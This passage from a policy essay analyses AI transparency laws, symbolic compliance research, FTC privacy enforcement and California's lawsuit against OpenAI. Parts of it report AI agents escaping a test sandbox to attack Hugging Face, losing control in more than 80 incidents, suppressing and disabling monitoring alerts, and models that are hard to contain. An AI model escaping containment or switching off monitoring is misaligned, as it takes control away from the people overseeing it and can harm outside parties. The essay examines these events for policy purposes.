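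California's victory was narrow. Bernal saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on free speech, and said further evidence might show that the summaries are of limited use to consumers. The summaries are vague enough to protect xAI's secrets, but that vagueness could hurt the state's case, because California has to show that they achieve something.

xAI has a similar difficulty. It argues that consumers would get little from the summaries but that rivals could use even a partial account of its sources to decide what data to collect. Both could be true, because a rival's engineers know much more than an ordinary customer. But if engineers can learn from a summary, independent researchers probably can too, and they can explain it to customers.

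The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI found no published decision as of 28 November. The court is deciding only whether to suspend the law for xAI during the lawsuit. For now, the duty to publish remains in force and the constitutional questions remain open.

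Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling could still affect SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws, although one of the groups supporting California thinks xAI's chances are low. SB 53 seems safer than AB 2013 from the property argument because it exempts trade secrets and concerns large-scale deaths, but it may be more vulnerable to a free speech challenge. The Ninth Circuit has already blocked a California law that made online services report on risks to children, partly because companies had to give opinions on what was harmful. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts instead of judgements, but SB 53 requires assessments of catastrophic risk, which involve much judgement. California could answer that each company chooses its own methods and reports its own conclusions.

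### What SB 53 lets developers black out

SB 53 avoids a fight over trade secrets by letting developers redact them from what they publish. Developers can also redact material to protect security or public safety, or to comply with the law (Kilpatrick Townsend, 2025). They must explain each redaction, but only as far as they can without revealing what it protects.

Suppose Halden, the invented developer from earlier, finds a cheap way to test whether a model could help someone design a pathogen. A competitor could copy the test as soon as it learned the basic idea, so Halden blacks out the whole description and writes that it has removed a testing method to protect a trade secret. Halden has probably complied with SB 53, even though readers can tell only that a test exists, not whether it works.

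*New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) warned of this problem while SB 53 was still a bill. Almost any valuable secret can qualify as a trade secret, including a testing procedure or the fact that a company is pursuing some capability. Courts usually rule on a trade secret claim only when someone sues, and until then a company has every reason to assume its claim is valid. Of the four state bills Hattingh examined, only California's didn't let the attorney general request the unredacted text. The final law requires Halden to keep that text but creates no procedure for officials to review or challenge a redaction.

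A developer may also have signed agreements to keep a partner's information confidential, but the trade secret exemption covers only the developer's own secrets (Martinez, 2025). The developer might argue that it has to redact the partner's secrets to comply with other laws, but it is unclear how much this would allow it to remove.

Hattingh proposes two changes. Developers should not be able to withhold trade secrets that the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk, and the state should be able to contest redactions, as it can under some rules on hazardous chemicals and fracking. He thinks the first change is urgent because property claims depend on expectations. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a law that would have let a state publish the ingredients of tobacco products, partly because tobacco companies had traditionally been allowed to keep them secret. If AI developers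 spend ten years redacting whatever they consider a trade secret, they could make the same argument against a stricter law.

His changes would help with redactions, but a company can often avoid redacting anything by being vague. Halden could replace the blacked-out passage with "we use a range of methods to assess biological risk". It would not have to justify that sentence, and it might have no fuller version to keep. A black bar shows readers that something is missing. SB 53 therefore makes a visible omission more trouble for a company than a vague sentence, when readers would want the reverse. A template requiring the name, date and result of each test would make it harder to hide omissions this way.

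### Models that stay inside the company

Even a perfect template would not help if a company never had to publish the report. SB 53 requires a model report only when a company releases the model to outsiders. AB 2013 similarly requires a developer to publish its data summary before offering a system to the public. Both laws depend on companies eventually releasing their important models.

That assumption may soon fail. Axios reported in "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release" (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

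If Halden kept its best model for its own engineers, it would never have to publish a report on that model. Halden's framework would still cover internal use, but the framework wouldn't have to name the model or give its test results, and the summaries the state receives are confidential. Outsiders might not know the model existed, and they would judge the company by reports on its weaker products.

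The trigger made more sense when the main danger was that a customer would misuse a model. Keeping a model inside the company reduces that danger, but a thief could still copy the weights, and the model could still evade the company's oversight while it writes software. The engineers may also be using it to build its successor, so a hidden flaw could affect later models that the company releases.

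Legislators could require a company to publish a short report within a few months of first relying on a model for its own work. Companies would object that this tells competitors how far ahead they are, and a report on a model that its developer can't reliably control might also interest thieves. Delaying the report and redacting parts of it would reduce both problems. New York's AI office might be able to require such reports under its existing power to write rules.

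## Compliance that exists mainly on paper

A company can publish every document a law requires, hide nothing, and still work as it did before. The best-developed explanation comes from the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied workplace discrimination law for more than twenty years. Her book *Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) sets out the full theory.

### How a policy becomes proof of good conduct

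The process begins with an unclear law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin but did not clearly define discrimination. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, summarising Edelman's early work, explains that employers therefore had to work out what the law meant and whether they were obeying it.

In practice, personnel managers, compliance staff and lawyers decided what complying with antidiscrimination law meant. They wrote antidiscrimination policies, opened equal opportunity offices and set up grievance procedures. Other employers copied these measures until they looked like a normal part of any well-run company. But many employers gave the new offices no authority to change how managers hired or promoted people. Managers also restated the law's aim in their own terms. In "diversity" programmes,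 they could count differences in dress alongside differences in race and treat racism as a clash of personalities.

None of the discrimination statutes explicitly requires these policies and offices, but employers' lawyers presented them as evidence of fairness, and judges increasingly accepted them without asking whether they worked. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity" because the organisations a law is meant to control end up shaping what that law requires.

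In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), an employee said her supervisor had harassed her. Under the company's anti-harassment policy, employees had to complain first to their immediate supervisor, who in her case was the man she was accusing. The policy also didn't promise protection from retaliation. The court acknowledged the problem but still ruled for the company, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

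In *When organizations rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested the theory on 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that deference, in which a judge treats a policy, office or procedure as a sign of fairness without properly examining it, became more common over time. In trial courts, it appeared in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In appeal courts, it rose from none before 1980 to almost 30% of opinions by the mid-1990s.

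*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same opinions to see who won. Each policy or office that a judge accepted without scrutiny was associated with a drop of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything. For an employee who otherwise had the sample's average chance of 43%, the chance would be about 20% with one such policy. If the judge had examined the policy and found it adequate, the chance would be about 19%, so employers did nearly as well when the judge accepted a policy without examining it.

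These figures don't prove that deference caused the rulings. A judge might decide for the employer first and then cite the policy to justify it. Krieger and her co-authors doubt that this explains the whole pattern, because the link was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. They add that, either way, other employers read the opinions and learn that a weak policy will protect them.

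Krieger and colleagues cite research on federal contractors that agreed to goals and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities. These targets, which the contractors had to meet and outsiders could measure, raised the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and networking programmes did little.

### Waldman inside the privacy office

The law professor Ari Waldman found the same process in privacy law. For *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at companies that sell compliance software. He also watched product demonstrations and read the industry's blogs and other literature. His later book, *Industry Unbound*, draws on nearly four years of interviews, surveys and field observation.

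Privacy law has many unclear duties, such as "privacy by design", which requires companies to build privacy into their products but lets them decide what that involves. Waldman found that compliance staff tended to interpret such duties as ways to reduce the company's risk of a lawsuit or an investigation. Where the rules were clear, they often required a procedure, and software could produce the paper trail automatically. Even regulators sometimes relied on industry to define a duty, as when some FTC settlements required encryption that met "industry standards".

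In *Privacy, Practice, and Performance* (2022), Waldman argues that people who keep completing privacy impact assessments come to think that filling in documents is what privacy law requires. This resembles Shapiro's complaint about the federal assessments. Likewise, when a company hires a chief privacy officer, other companies come to see hiring one as the way to comply. In an earlier study, Waldman found that engineers built a narrow version of privacy law into their products. A record showing that every engineer had attended a training course would not have revealed this.

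This can happen without bad faith. A review of *Industry Unbound* on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss one another's work, describes well-meaning, well-trained privacy staff whose employers limited their influence and redirected their work towards collecting data. Waldman's interviewees tended to measure progress by how far they had turned legal duties into forms and checklists, which were easier to count than harms prevented.

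Interviews like these are good evidence of how symbolic compliance works but weak evidence of how common it is. Solove, who wants to weaken the effect of consent, disagrees with part of Waldman's conclusion. He writes on his blog, TeachPrivacy, that many company privacy programmes are generally a good thing despite significant shortcomings.

### When vague duties led to better practice

The main evidence against Waldman comes from Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley. They first interviewed nine leading American privacy officers, then extended the research to Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom for their book *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They found the best practices in the United States and Germany, where companies had more room to interpret their duties. If unclear law led to empty compliance, the countries with the most detailed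 rules should have done best. American and German privacy officers were more likely to hold senior positions and have a say in product design, while companies in France and Spain concentrated more on completing the procedures the law listed.

Their explanation is that a vague duty worries a company if an active regulator might enforce it. An American company in the 2000s couldn't assume that completing a checklist was enough, because the FTC could decide that some new practice was unfair or deceptive. State laws that required companies to tell customers about data breaches added the threat of bad publicity. Companies therefore had to think about what customers would object to, and privacy officers gained influence because they could predict it.

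Part of the disagreement probably comes from whom the researchers interviewed. Bamberger and Mulligan deliberately chose leaders in the field, and a privacy chief has some reason to describe the job as influential. Waldman also spoke to engineers and software vendors, who see how much of a policy makes it into the product. Both accounts could be true of the same company if its privacy officer advises the board but its engineers have barely heard from the privacy office.

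Both accounts also find that an unclear law gives power to the people inside the company who interpret it. How they use that power seems to depend on whether they have authority over the product and whether someone outside will judge the results. In Edelman's cases the judge often looked only at the policy, while Bamberger and Mulligan's companies expected a regulator to examine what they did with data. This difference would also explain why the contractors' hiring targets worked when diversity training didn't.

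If this is right, a vague duty is most likely to fail when the regulator is passive. *Privacy on the Ground* can't establish that on its own, since the countries differed in many other ways. German law, for instance, required many companies to appoint a data protection officer. But New York City has since tried a disclosure law that gave companies wide discretion and had very little enforcement.

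### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or choose employees for promotion. An employer must hire an independent auditor each year to test the software for bias by sex and race. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the software.

The auditor has to report an "impact ratio" for each group, which is the group's success rate divided by that of the most successful group. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can report a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software.

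For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for these documents as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice, including 11 that had posted both. Most of the employers recruit Cornell graduates or offer popular internships, so the rates might differ for other kinds of jobs.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. It applies only if software "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement, which the city's rules limit to three situations:

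- The employer relies on the software's score or ranking alone.
- It gives the score more weight than any other factor.
- It uses the score to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's decision.

Two companies could therefore use identical software and have different duties because one says its recruiters give more weight to interviews, a claim nobody outside the company can check. A missing audit might mean that the employer used no such software, had decided that the law didn't apply, was still looking for an auditor, or was hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can't tell whether a company without a posted audit is breaking the law or is outside it. Of the 26 employers that replied when they wrote to them, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer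 that its software wasn't covered.

The published results were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors had told researchers in a related study that many, and perhaps most, products on the market would fail that test. Some clients paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. That choice could be rational, because the maximum penalty of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, while a poor score could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case under federal law.

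A longer search by Gerchick and colleagues had similar results. By November 2024, they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits, but audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The city kept no public collection of the audits, and some employers erased earlier results by posting each new audit at the same web address.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection could have used its legal powers to ask the silent employers how they used their software. It relied instead on complaints, and applicants can't easily complain about software they don't know exists. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the department's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The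 department found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department also had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

So the documents that employers posted got little scrutiny, and employers that posted nothing got even less. The law still had some effect. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York City. The researchers think the law is most likely to help by making employers pause and examine what their tools do, but they could not tell whether it had reduced discrimination.

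### Signs that a safety framework is more than a document

Frontier AI laws create most of the conditions Edelman's theory describes. Because SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk, a developer's own staff decide what its safety framework means in practice, and companies can copy one another until one kind of framework looks normal. Judges could then defer to it, much as they deferred to grievance procedures. SB 53 penalizes developers that break their own frameworks, a protection discrimination law lacked, but the penalty helps only if a developer promises something difficult and doesn't weaken the promise first.

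Null compliance is less of a problem for frameworks, since there are few large frontier developers and everyone would notice if one had no framework. It is a serious problem for individual models, because outsiders often can't tell which ones are above the computing threshold.

The table lists signs that could help outsiders tell a working framework from a symbolic one.

| Look at | Sign of substance | Sign of a symbol |
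|---|---|---|
| Releases | Test results delayed or restricted a release | No test result ever affected a release |
| Thresholds | Reaching one led to costly safeguards | The company redefined thresholds as its models approached them |
| Resources | Safety staff got the money and computing power they were promised | The company announced a budget and didn't deliver it |
| Authority | Someone outside the product team has stopped a launch | Safety staff can only advise |

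There is some evidence of delayed releases. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model whose weights it planned to publish, saying it needed more time for safety tests, and released it in August. The delay had a practical purpose, because a company can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. But it lasted only weeks, and outsiders can't tell whether the framework caused it. Axios's November 2026 report on the models that Anthropic and OpenAI haven't released is harder to interpret, since the companies may still use them internally.

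The clearest case of a threshold changing a decision came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security and stronger filters to block help with weapons. It did so because it could not rule out that the model had reached a danger level defined in its framework. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day without those protections. The framework therefore seems to have affected how Anthropic released Opus 4, although it did not stop the release.

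In the best-known case involving resources for AI safety, OpenAI promised in 2023 to give a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on how to control future superhuman AI. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team never received it, and OpenAI disbanded the team that month. The promise was separate from the company's safety framework, but it shows why an announced budget is poor evidence of what a team will receive.

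The frameworks partly show who has authority. Under the version OpenAI published in April 2025, a safety advisory group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to release a model, and the board can reverse the decision. The value of the board's power depends on whether it would overrule a chief executive who wanted to launch, which a published framework can't show.

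Employees who leave can sometimes say more about a company. According to "OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns..." (Digital Market Reports, October 2026), David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

Robinson's criticism deserves weight because someone who writes safety reports is well placed to compare them with what the company does. But it is one person's judgement of a culture, and it doesn't show that any particular report was false or that the framework never changed a decision. OpenAI's reply is also general, but the company could support it by naming the releases it slowed and the test results behind each delay.

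SB 53 requires a framework to describe the company's internal governance, but it doesn't require the company to publish its safety budget or list the decisions its framework changed. Legislators could require both in the yearly review, along with any cases where executives overruled the safety staff. An empty list might only mean that the company built safe models that year. But if the list stayed empty for several years while the company's models became much more capable, regulators would have a good reason to ask whether the framework was having any effect.

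## Enforcing a company's own promises

Under SB 53 a developer decides what its safety framework promises, and the state can penalise the developer for breaking those promises. The FTC has enforced privacy policies in much the same way since the late 1990s, so its record gives some idea of what California can expect.

### How the FTC polices privacy policies

The FTC can act against deceptive business practices. Under a policy the agency adopted in 1983, a practice is deceptive if it involves a statement or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that would affect the consumer's choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

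In 2014 the FTC used this power against Snapchat. The company had told users that photos and videos sent through its app would disappear for good a few seconds after the recipient opened them. According to the FTC's complaint, recipients could easily keep them by logging in through another company's app, which saved whatever arrived. Until October 2013, recipients could also connect their phone to a computer and copy the videos they had received, because Snapchat stored those files unencrypted in a part of the phone that anyone could browse.

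Snapchat also stated in its privacy policy that it did not track users' location, but its Android app was sending location data to an analytics company. The FTC made its case by comparing the company's statements with what the app did.

Snapchat settled and agreed not to misrepresent its privacy practices, to set up a privacy programme, and to have an outside professional assess the programme for 20 years. It paid no fine, because the FTC generally can't get one for a first deception. Breaking a settlement costs much more. Facebook agreed to a similar settlement in 2011, and in 2019 it accepted a $5 billion penalty, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year, after the FTC accused it of violating the terms.

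### Why a vague promise is safer

Snapchat could probably have avoided the charge about location by not mentioning location in its privacy policy. No general federal law required it to have a policy, and its app could have sent the same data without contradicting anything the company had said. The FTC can also treat silence as deceptive, but deception is much easier to prove when a company has made a false statement.

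In *Privacy Harms and the Effectiveness of the Notice and Choice Framework*, Reidenberg, Russell and colleagues (2014) reviewed ten years of federal class actions over online privacy, along with the FTC's complaints and settlements. They concluded that companies might have avoided some of the alleged wrongs by including a particular statement in the notice, but that no statement could have cured others. They also point out that people sue only over practices they discover, so the court records leave out whatever companies kept secret.

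Halden, the invented developer from earlier, could promise in its safety framework to hold back any model that scores above 20% on a named test of biological weapons risk until an outside expert approves the model's safeguards. If Halden then released a model that scored 25% without getting that approval, anyone who had the score could show that Halden had broken its promise.

Halden could instead promise to "apply safeguards appropriate to the level of risk". The state would then need experts to testify that the safeguards were inappropriate, and Halden would bring experts who disagreed. Halden might do the same work under either promise, but the precise one exposes it to more penalties. A law that punishes broken promises therefore discourages companies from making precise ones, unless it also requires precision.

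### The case for the FTC's approach

Solove is critical of consent but views this kind of enforcement more favorably. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), he and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog acknowledge that nearly all the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, which left very few court rulings. But privacy lawyers studied the settlements and advised their clients to follow them, much as they would a judge's decision. Solove and Hartzog argue that the FTC's standards gradually became more specific and went beyond what companies had promised.

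Enforcement can make a vague promise more specific. The drug company Eli Lilly had assured users of its websites that it had security measures in place. In 2001 an employee sent an email that showed every recipient the addresses of all 669 people who had signed up for a medication reminder service, including users of the antidepressant Prozac. Eli Lilly hadn't specifically promised to train that employee or to test the program that sent the email, but the FTC treated its failure to do either as evidence that its general assurance was false. Other companies could learn from the case what such an assurance required.

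The FTC also stopped companies from using fine print as a defence. Sears offered people $10 to install software that would track their "online browsing". The software also recorded information such as online bank statements, which Sears explained only deep in a long licence agreement. In 2009 the FTC called this deceptive, even though the agreement disclosed the tracking.

Courts don't always accept standards built this way. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical testing company, to run a reasonable security programme, because the order didn't specify what LabMD had to do. The method also depends on a steady supply of cases. The FTC could choose among thousands of companies that made similar mistakes with customers' data, but there are only a few large frontier developers. California might wait years for enough lawsuits to establish what "appropriate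 safeguards" means for an AI model.

### What SB 53 adds to the FTC's method

SB 53 applies the FTC's method to safety frameworks and to statements about catastrophic risk, but is stricter in some ways. Halden must publish a framework covering all ten subjects in the law, so it can't protect itself by saying nothing. If it breaks a promise in the framework, the state doesn't have to show that the promise misled anyone. A court can also penalise a first violation.

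Specifying which subjects a company must cover only partly solves the problem of vagueness. Halden must explain how it handles dangerous capabilities, but it could argue that a sentence about appropriate safeguards counts as an explanation. New York's requirement to describe each subject "in detail" will give officials a better reason to reject that sentence.

SB 53 is weaker than the FTC's approach when a company changes its promises. Gateway Learning, which sold Hooked on Phonics, had promised not to rent out customers' personal information. It later rewrote its privacy policy to allow this and rented out information it had collected under the old policy. The FTC called this unfair in a 2004 case, so the original promise still applied to that information.

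A model has no such protection. Halden could promise strict safeguards in its framework while training one, then loosen the framework and release the model under the new version, possibly before it had to publish the change. The legislature could close this gap by requiring companies to publish a weaker framework some time before relying on it, or by holding each model to the framework in force when its training began.

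### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own Preparedness Framework. The dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI had just released. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the framework's "high" risk level for cybersecurity.

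OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the safety report published with the model, OpenAI had written that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, and a spokesperson said the company's tests and internal experts supported that view. The company said it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53.

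But OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

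The obvious weakness in OpenAI's position is that the company wrote the rule, decided what it meant and judged whether its own model met the condition. It also published its reading of the rule on the day it released the model. If a court accepted an explanation issued that late, a developer could wait to see a model's test results before deciding what its framework required.

The state would have had difficulties too. Judges often read an unclear contract against the side that wrote it, but a company facing a penalty can argue that it had no fair warning of what the law required. SB 53 also excuses a reasonable statement made in good faith, which could protect OpenAI's public claim that it had complied. The exception covers only statements, so it wouldn't necessarily excuse a failure to put the safeguards in place.

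The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. However the framework should be read, outsiders could make the complaint only because OpenAI had tied particular safeguards to a particular risk level. A company that had promised only appropriate safeguards would have been much harder to accuse. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law's minimum as "just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

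### Looser frameworks

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by withdrawing it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reported in its latest AI Safety Index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels (described in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, July 2026). The institute campaigns for much stricter limits on AI, so it isn't neutral, but the companies' own documents support at least part of its finding.

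Anthropic made the clearest change. In 2023 it committed to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026, about two weeks after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, it published a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer committed it to pause regardless of what competitors did. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors moved ahead. The new policy also commits Anthropic to publishing regular reports on risk, so it isn't weaker in every respect.

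That change may not count as a change to Anthropic's framework under SB 53. In December 2025 the company published a separate document to comply with the law and described the scaling policy as voluntary. A developer that does this can put its more ambitious promises in a document that California may not be able to enforce. The state could still act if the developer lied about how it manages catastrophic risk.

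In the framework it published in April 2025, before SB 53 became law, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind has likewise written that whether it adopts the measures in its framework may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones.

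Using such a clause doesn't violate a developer's framework, so the state can't punish it under SB 53. The law therefore lets companies promise less, but the evidence doesn't show that it caused them to do so. The companies cite competition, not fear of fines, as their reason for these clauses and revisions, and OpenAI's clause is older than the law.

### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI after some of its AI agents escaped from a test in July and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta accuses the company of telling the public that it tested models in secure, closely monitored environments when it had failed to follow its own internal policies. He argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous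 models in a flawed environment.

Bonta also claims that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The gap alone doesn't prove deception, because some of the other incidents may have been minor or harmed nobody outside the company, and SB 53 doesn't require a developer to publish its incidents. The gap would matter much more if OpenAI had led the public to believe it knew of only 27. Bonta says the company refused to give investigators details of the full set and answered his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public material and redacted messages.

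OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also said in a statement that since July it has published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified the affected organisations, and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

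These steps are relevant to whether OpenAI needs a court order now, but they don't address the claim that it misled people before July. The argument about other labs may even help Bonta, because the attack is harder to call unforeseeable if every major developer knew that agents could escape from tests.

Bonta also uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it. Boone notes that Bonta cites the company's October report that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. A regulator should use evidence like this, but other developers may decide it is safer to publish less.

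### Why the suit relies on older laws

The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code section on public nuisances, but not SB 53. Xinhua and Smalley describe the same two claims. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares.

The older laws have several advantages for Bonta over SB 53, though SB 53 might seem the natural choice because he accuses a large developer of breaking its own rules. He alleges that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework calls for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report.

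According to KQED, SB 53's duty to report incidents didn't cover the July attack because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. To win a case based on OpenAI's framework instead, the state would have to prove that the company broke a definite promise about monitoring research tests. Given the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, the state could expect OpenAI to call the wording unclear.

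The Unfair Competition Law lets Bonta base a claim on any misleading public statement, including one in a blog post. He can also argue that the testing was unfair regardless of what OpenAI had promised, and the nuisance claim doesn't depend on a promise. The FTC can likewise act against unfair practices that a company never promised to avoid.

The remedies also differ. SB 53 provides for a civil penalty, while Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The two approaches can overlap because the Unfair Competition Law treats a violation of another law as an "unlawful" practice. If evidence showed that OpenAI had broken its framework, the state could argue that this was also unfair competition.

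Private groups can't enforce SB 53, but they can try suing under the older Unfair Competition Law. Four days before Bonta sued, several nonprofits filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. OpenAI had asked California in August to add rules to SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

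### What a broken promise could cost

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, according to press reports, and is probably higher now. The table compares that figure with the maximum penalties under different laws, counting each of 80 incidents as one violation, which a judge might well refuse to do. The New York and Illinois laws weren't yet in force when the incidents occurred, so that row only illustrates how their penalties add up.

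| Law | Calculation | Maximum | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | 1 × $1 million | $1 million | 0.008% |
| SB 53, 80 violations | 80 × $1 million | $80 million | 0.6% |
| New York or Illinois, 80 violations | $1 million + (79 × $3 million) | $238 million | 1.8% |
| Unfair Competition Law, 80 violations | 80 × $2,500 × 2 defendants | $400,000 | 0.003% |
| EU AI Act | 3% × $13 billion | $390 million | 3% |

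The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, an amount OpenAI took in about every 40 minutes in 2025. Even for the smallest company that the law treats as a large developer, with revenue just over $500 million, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

The figure for the Unfair Competition Law could be far too low, because the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. Headwaters Wire reports roughly 17,600 separate actions in the July attack. If each were a violation by both defendants, the maximum would be $88 million. Courts have accepted large counts before. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after counting the company's deceptive marketing communications separately.

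Fines of this size may not change a company's decision about a launch. Suppose OpenAI had to delay a model by a week to keep a promise in its framework, and the delay cost it just 1% of that week's revenue. At the 2025 rate, that would be $2.5 million. A company that cared only about money would be better off breaking the promise and paying the $1 million fine, even if it were certain the state would catch it.

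A lawsuit also takes up a company's time, adds legal fees and damages public trust, and these losses may worry the company more than the fine. A court order could hurt OpenAI even more if a judge stopped it from testing its most capable models until it could show that its monitoring worked.

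## Checking whether disclosures are true

A penalty for false statements deters a company only if someone is likely to find out that they are false. Suppose a confident claim about safety is worth *g* to a developer in extra sales, someone will expose it with probability *p* if it is false, and exposure would cost the developer *L* in fines and lost business. A developer that cares only about money will make the false claim whenever

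*g* > *pL*.

If a company would lose $10 million (*L*) when a false claim is exposed, and the chance of exposure (*p*) is 1%, it profits on average from any false claim worth more than $100,000. Legislators can raise the fine, but if nobody checks disclosures, *p* stays close to zero and even a very large fine has little effect.

Honest developers are also at a disadvantage when nobody can check disclosures. If two companies are equally unsure whether their models could help someone make a pathogen, one might report that its tests were inconclusive while the other reports that it found no significant risk. Customers who can't check either statement will tend to prefer the second company. That company may not have lied, because a developer that runs only easy tests can truthfully say that its model passed them all. The first company then has a reason to write more confidently next time, or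 to test less.

### Apps that contradicted their policies

Researchers can check some privacy claims without a company's help, because they can record the data an app sends over the internet. *MAPS* (Zimmeck et al., 2019) used software to compare the code of 1,035,853 free Android apps with their privacy policies. Many apps had no policy, and the existing policies often didn't mention things the apps could do. For location data alone, 12.1% of the apps had at least one potential breach of privacy rules. The breaches are only potential because an app may contain code it never runs.

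*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Andow et al., 2020) compared the privacy policies of 13,796 Android apps with the data the apps sent and who received it. Up to 42.4% of the apps sent personal data in ways that their policies misdescribed or left out. Checking the recipient made the test stricter, because a policy might say that the app collects a phone's location without saying that an advertising company receives it. The figure is an upper limit because the software used to analyze the policies sometimes misread them.

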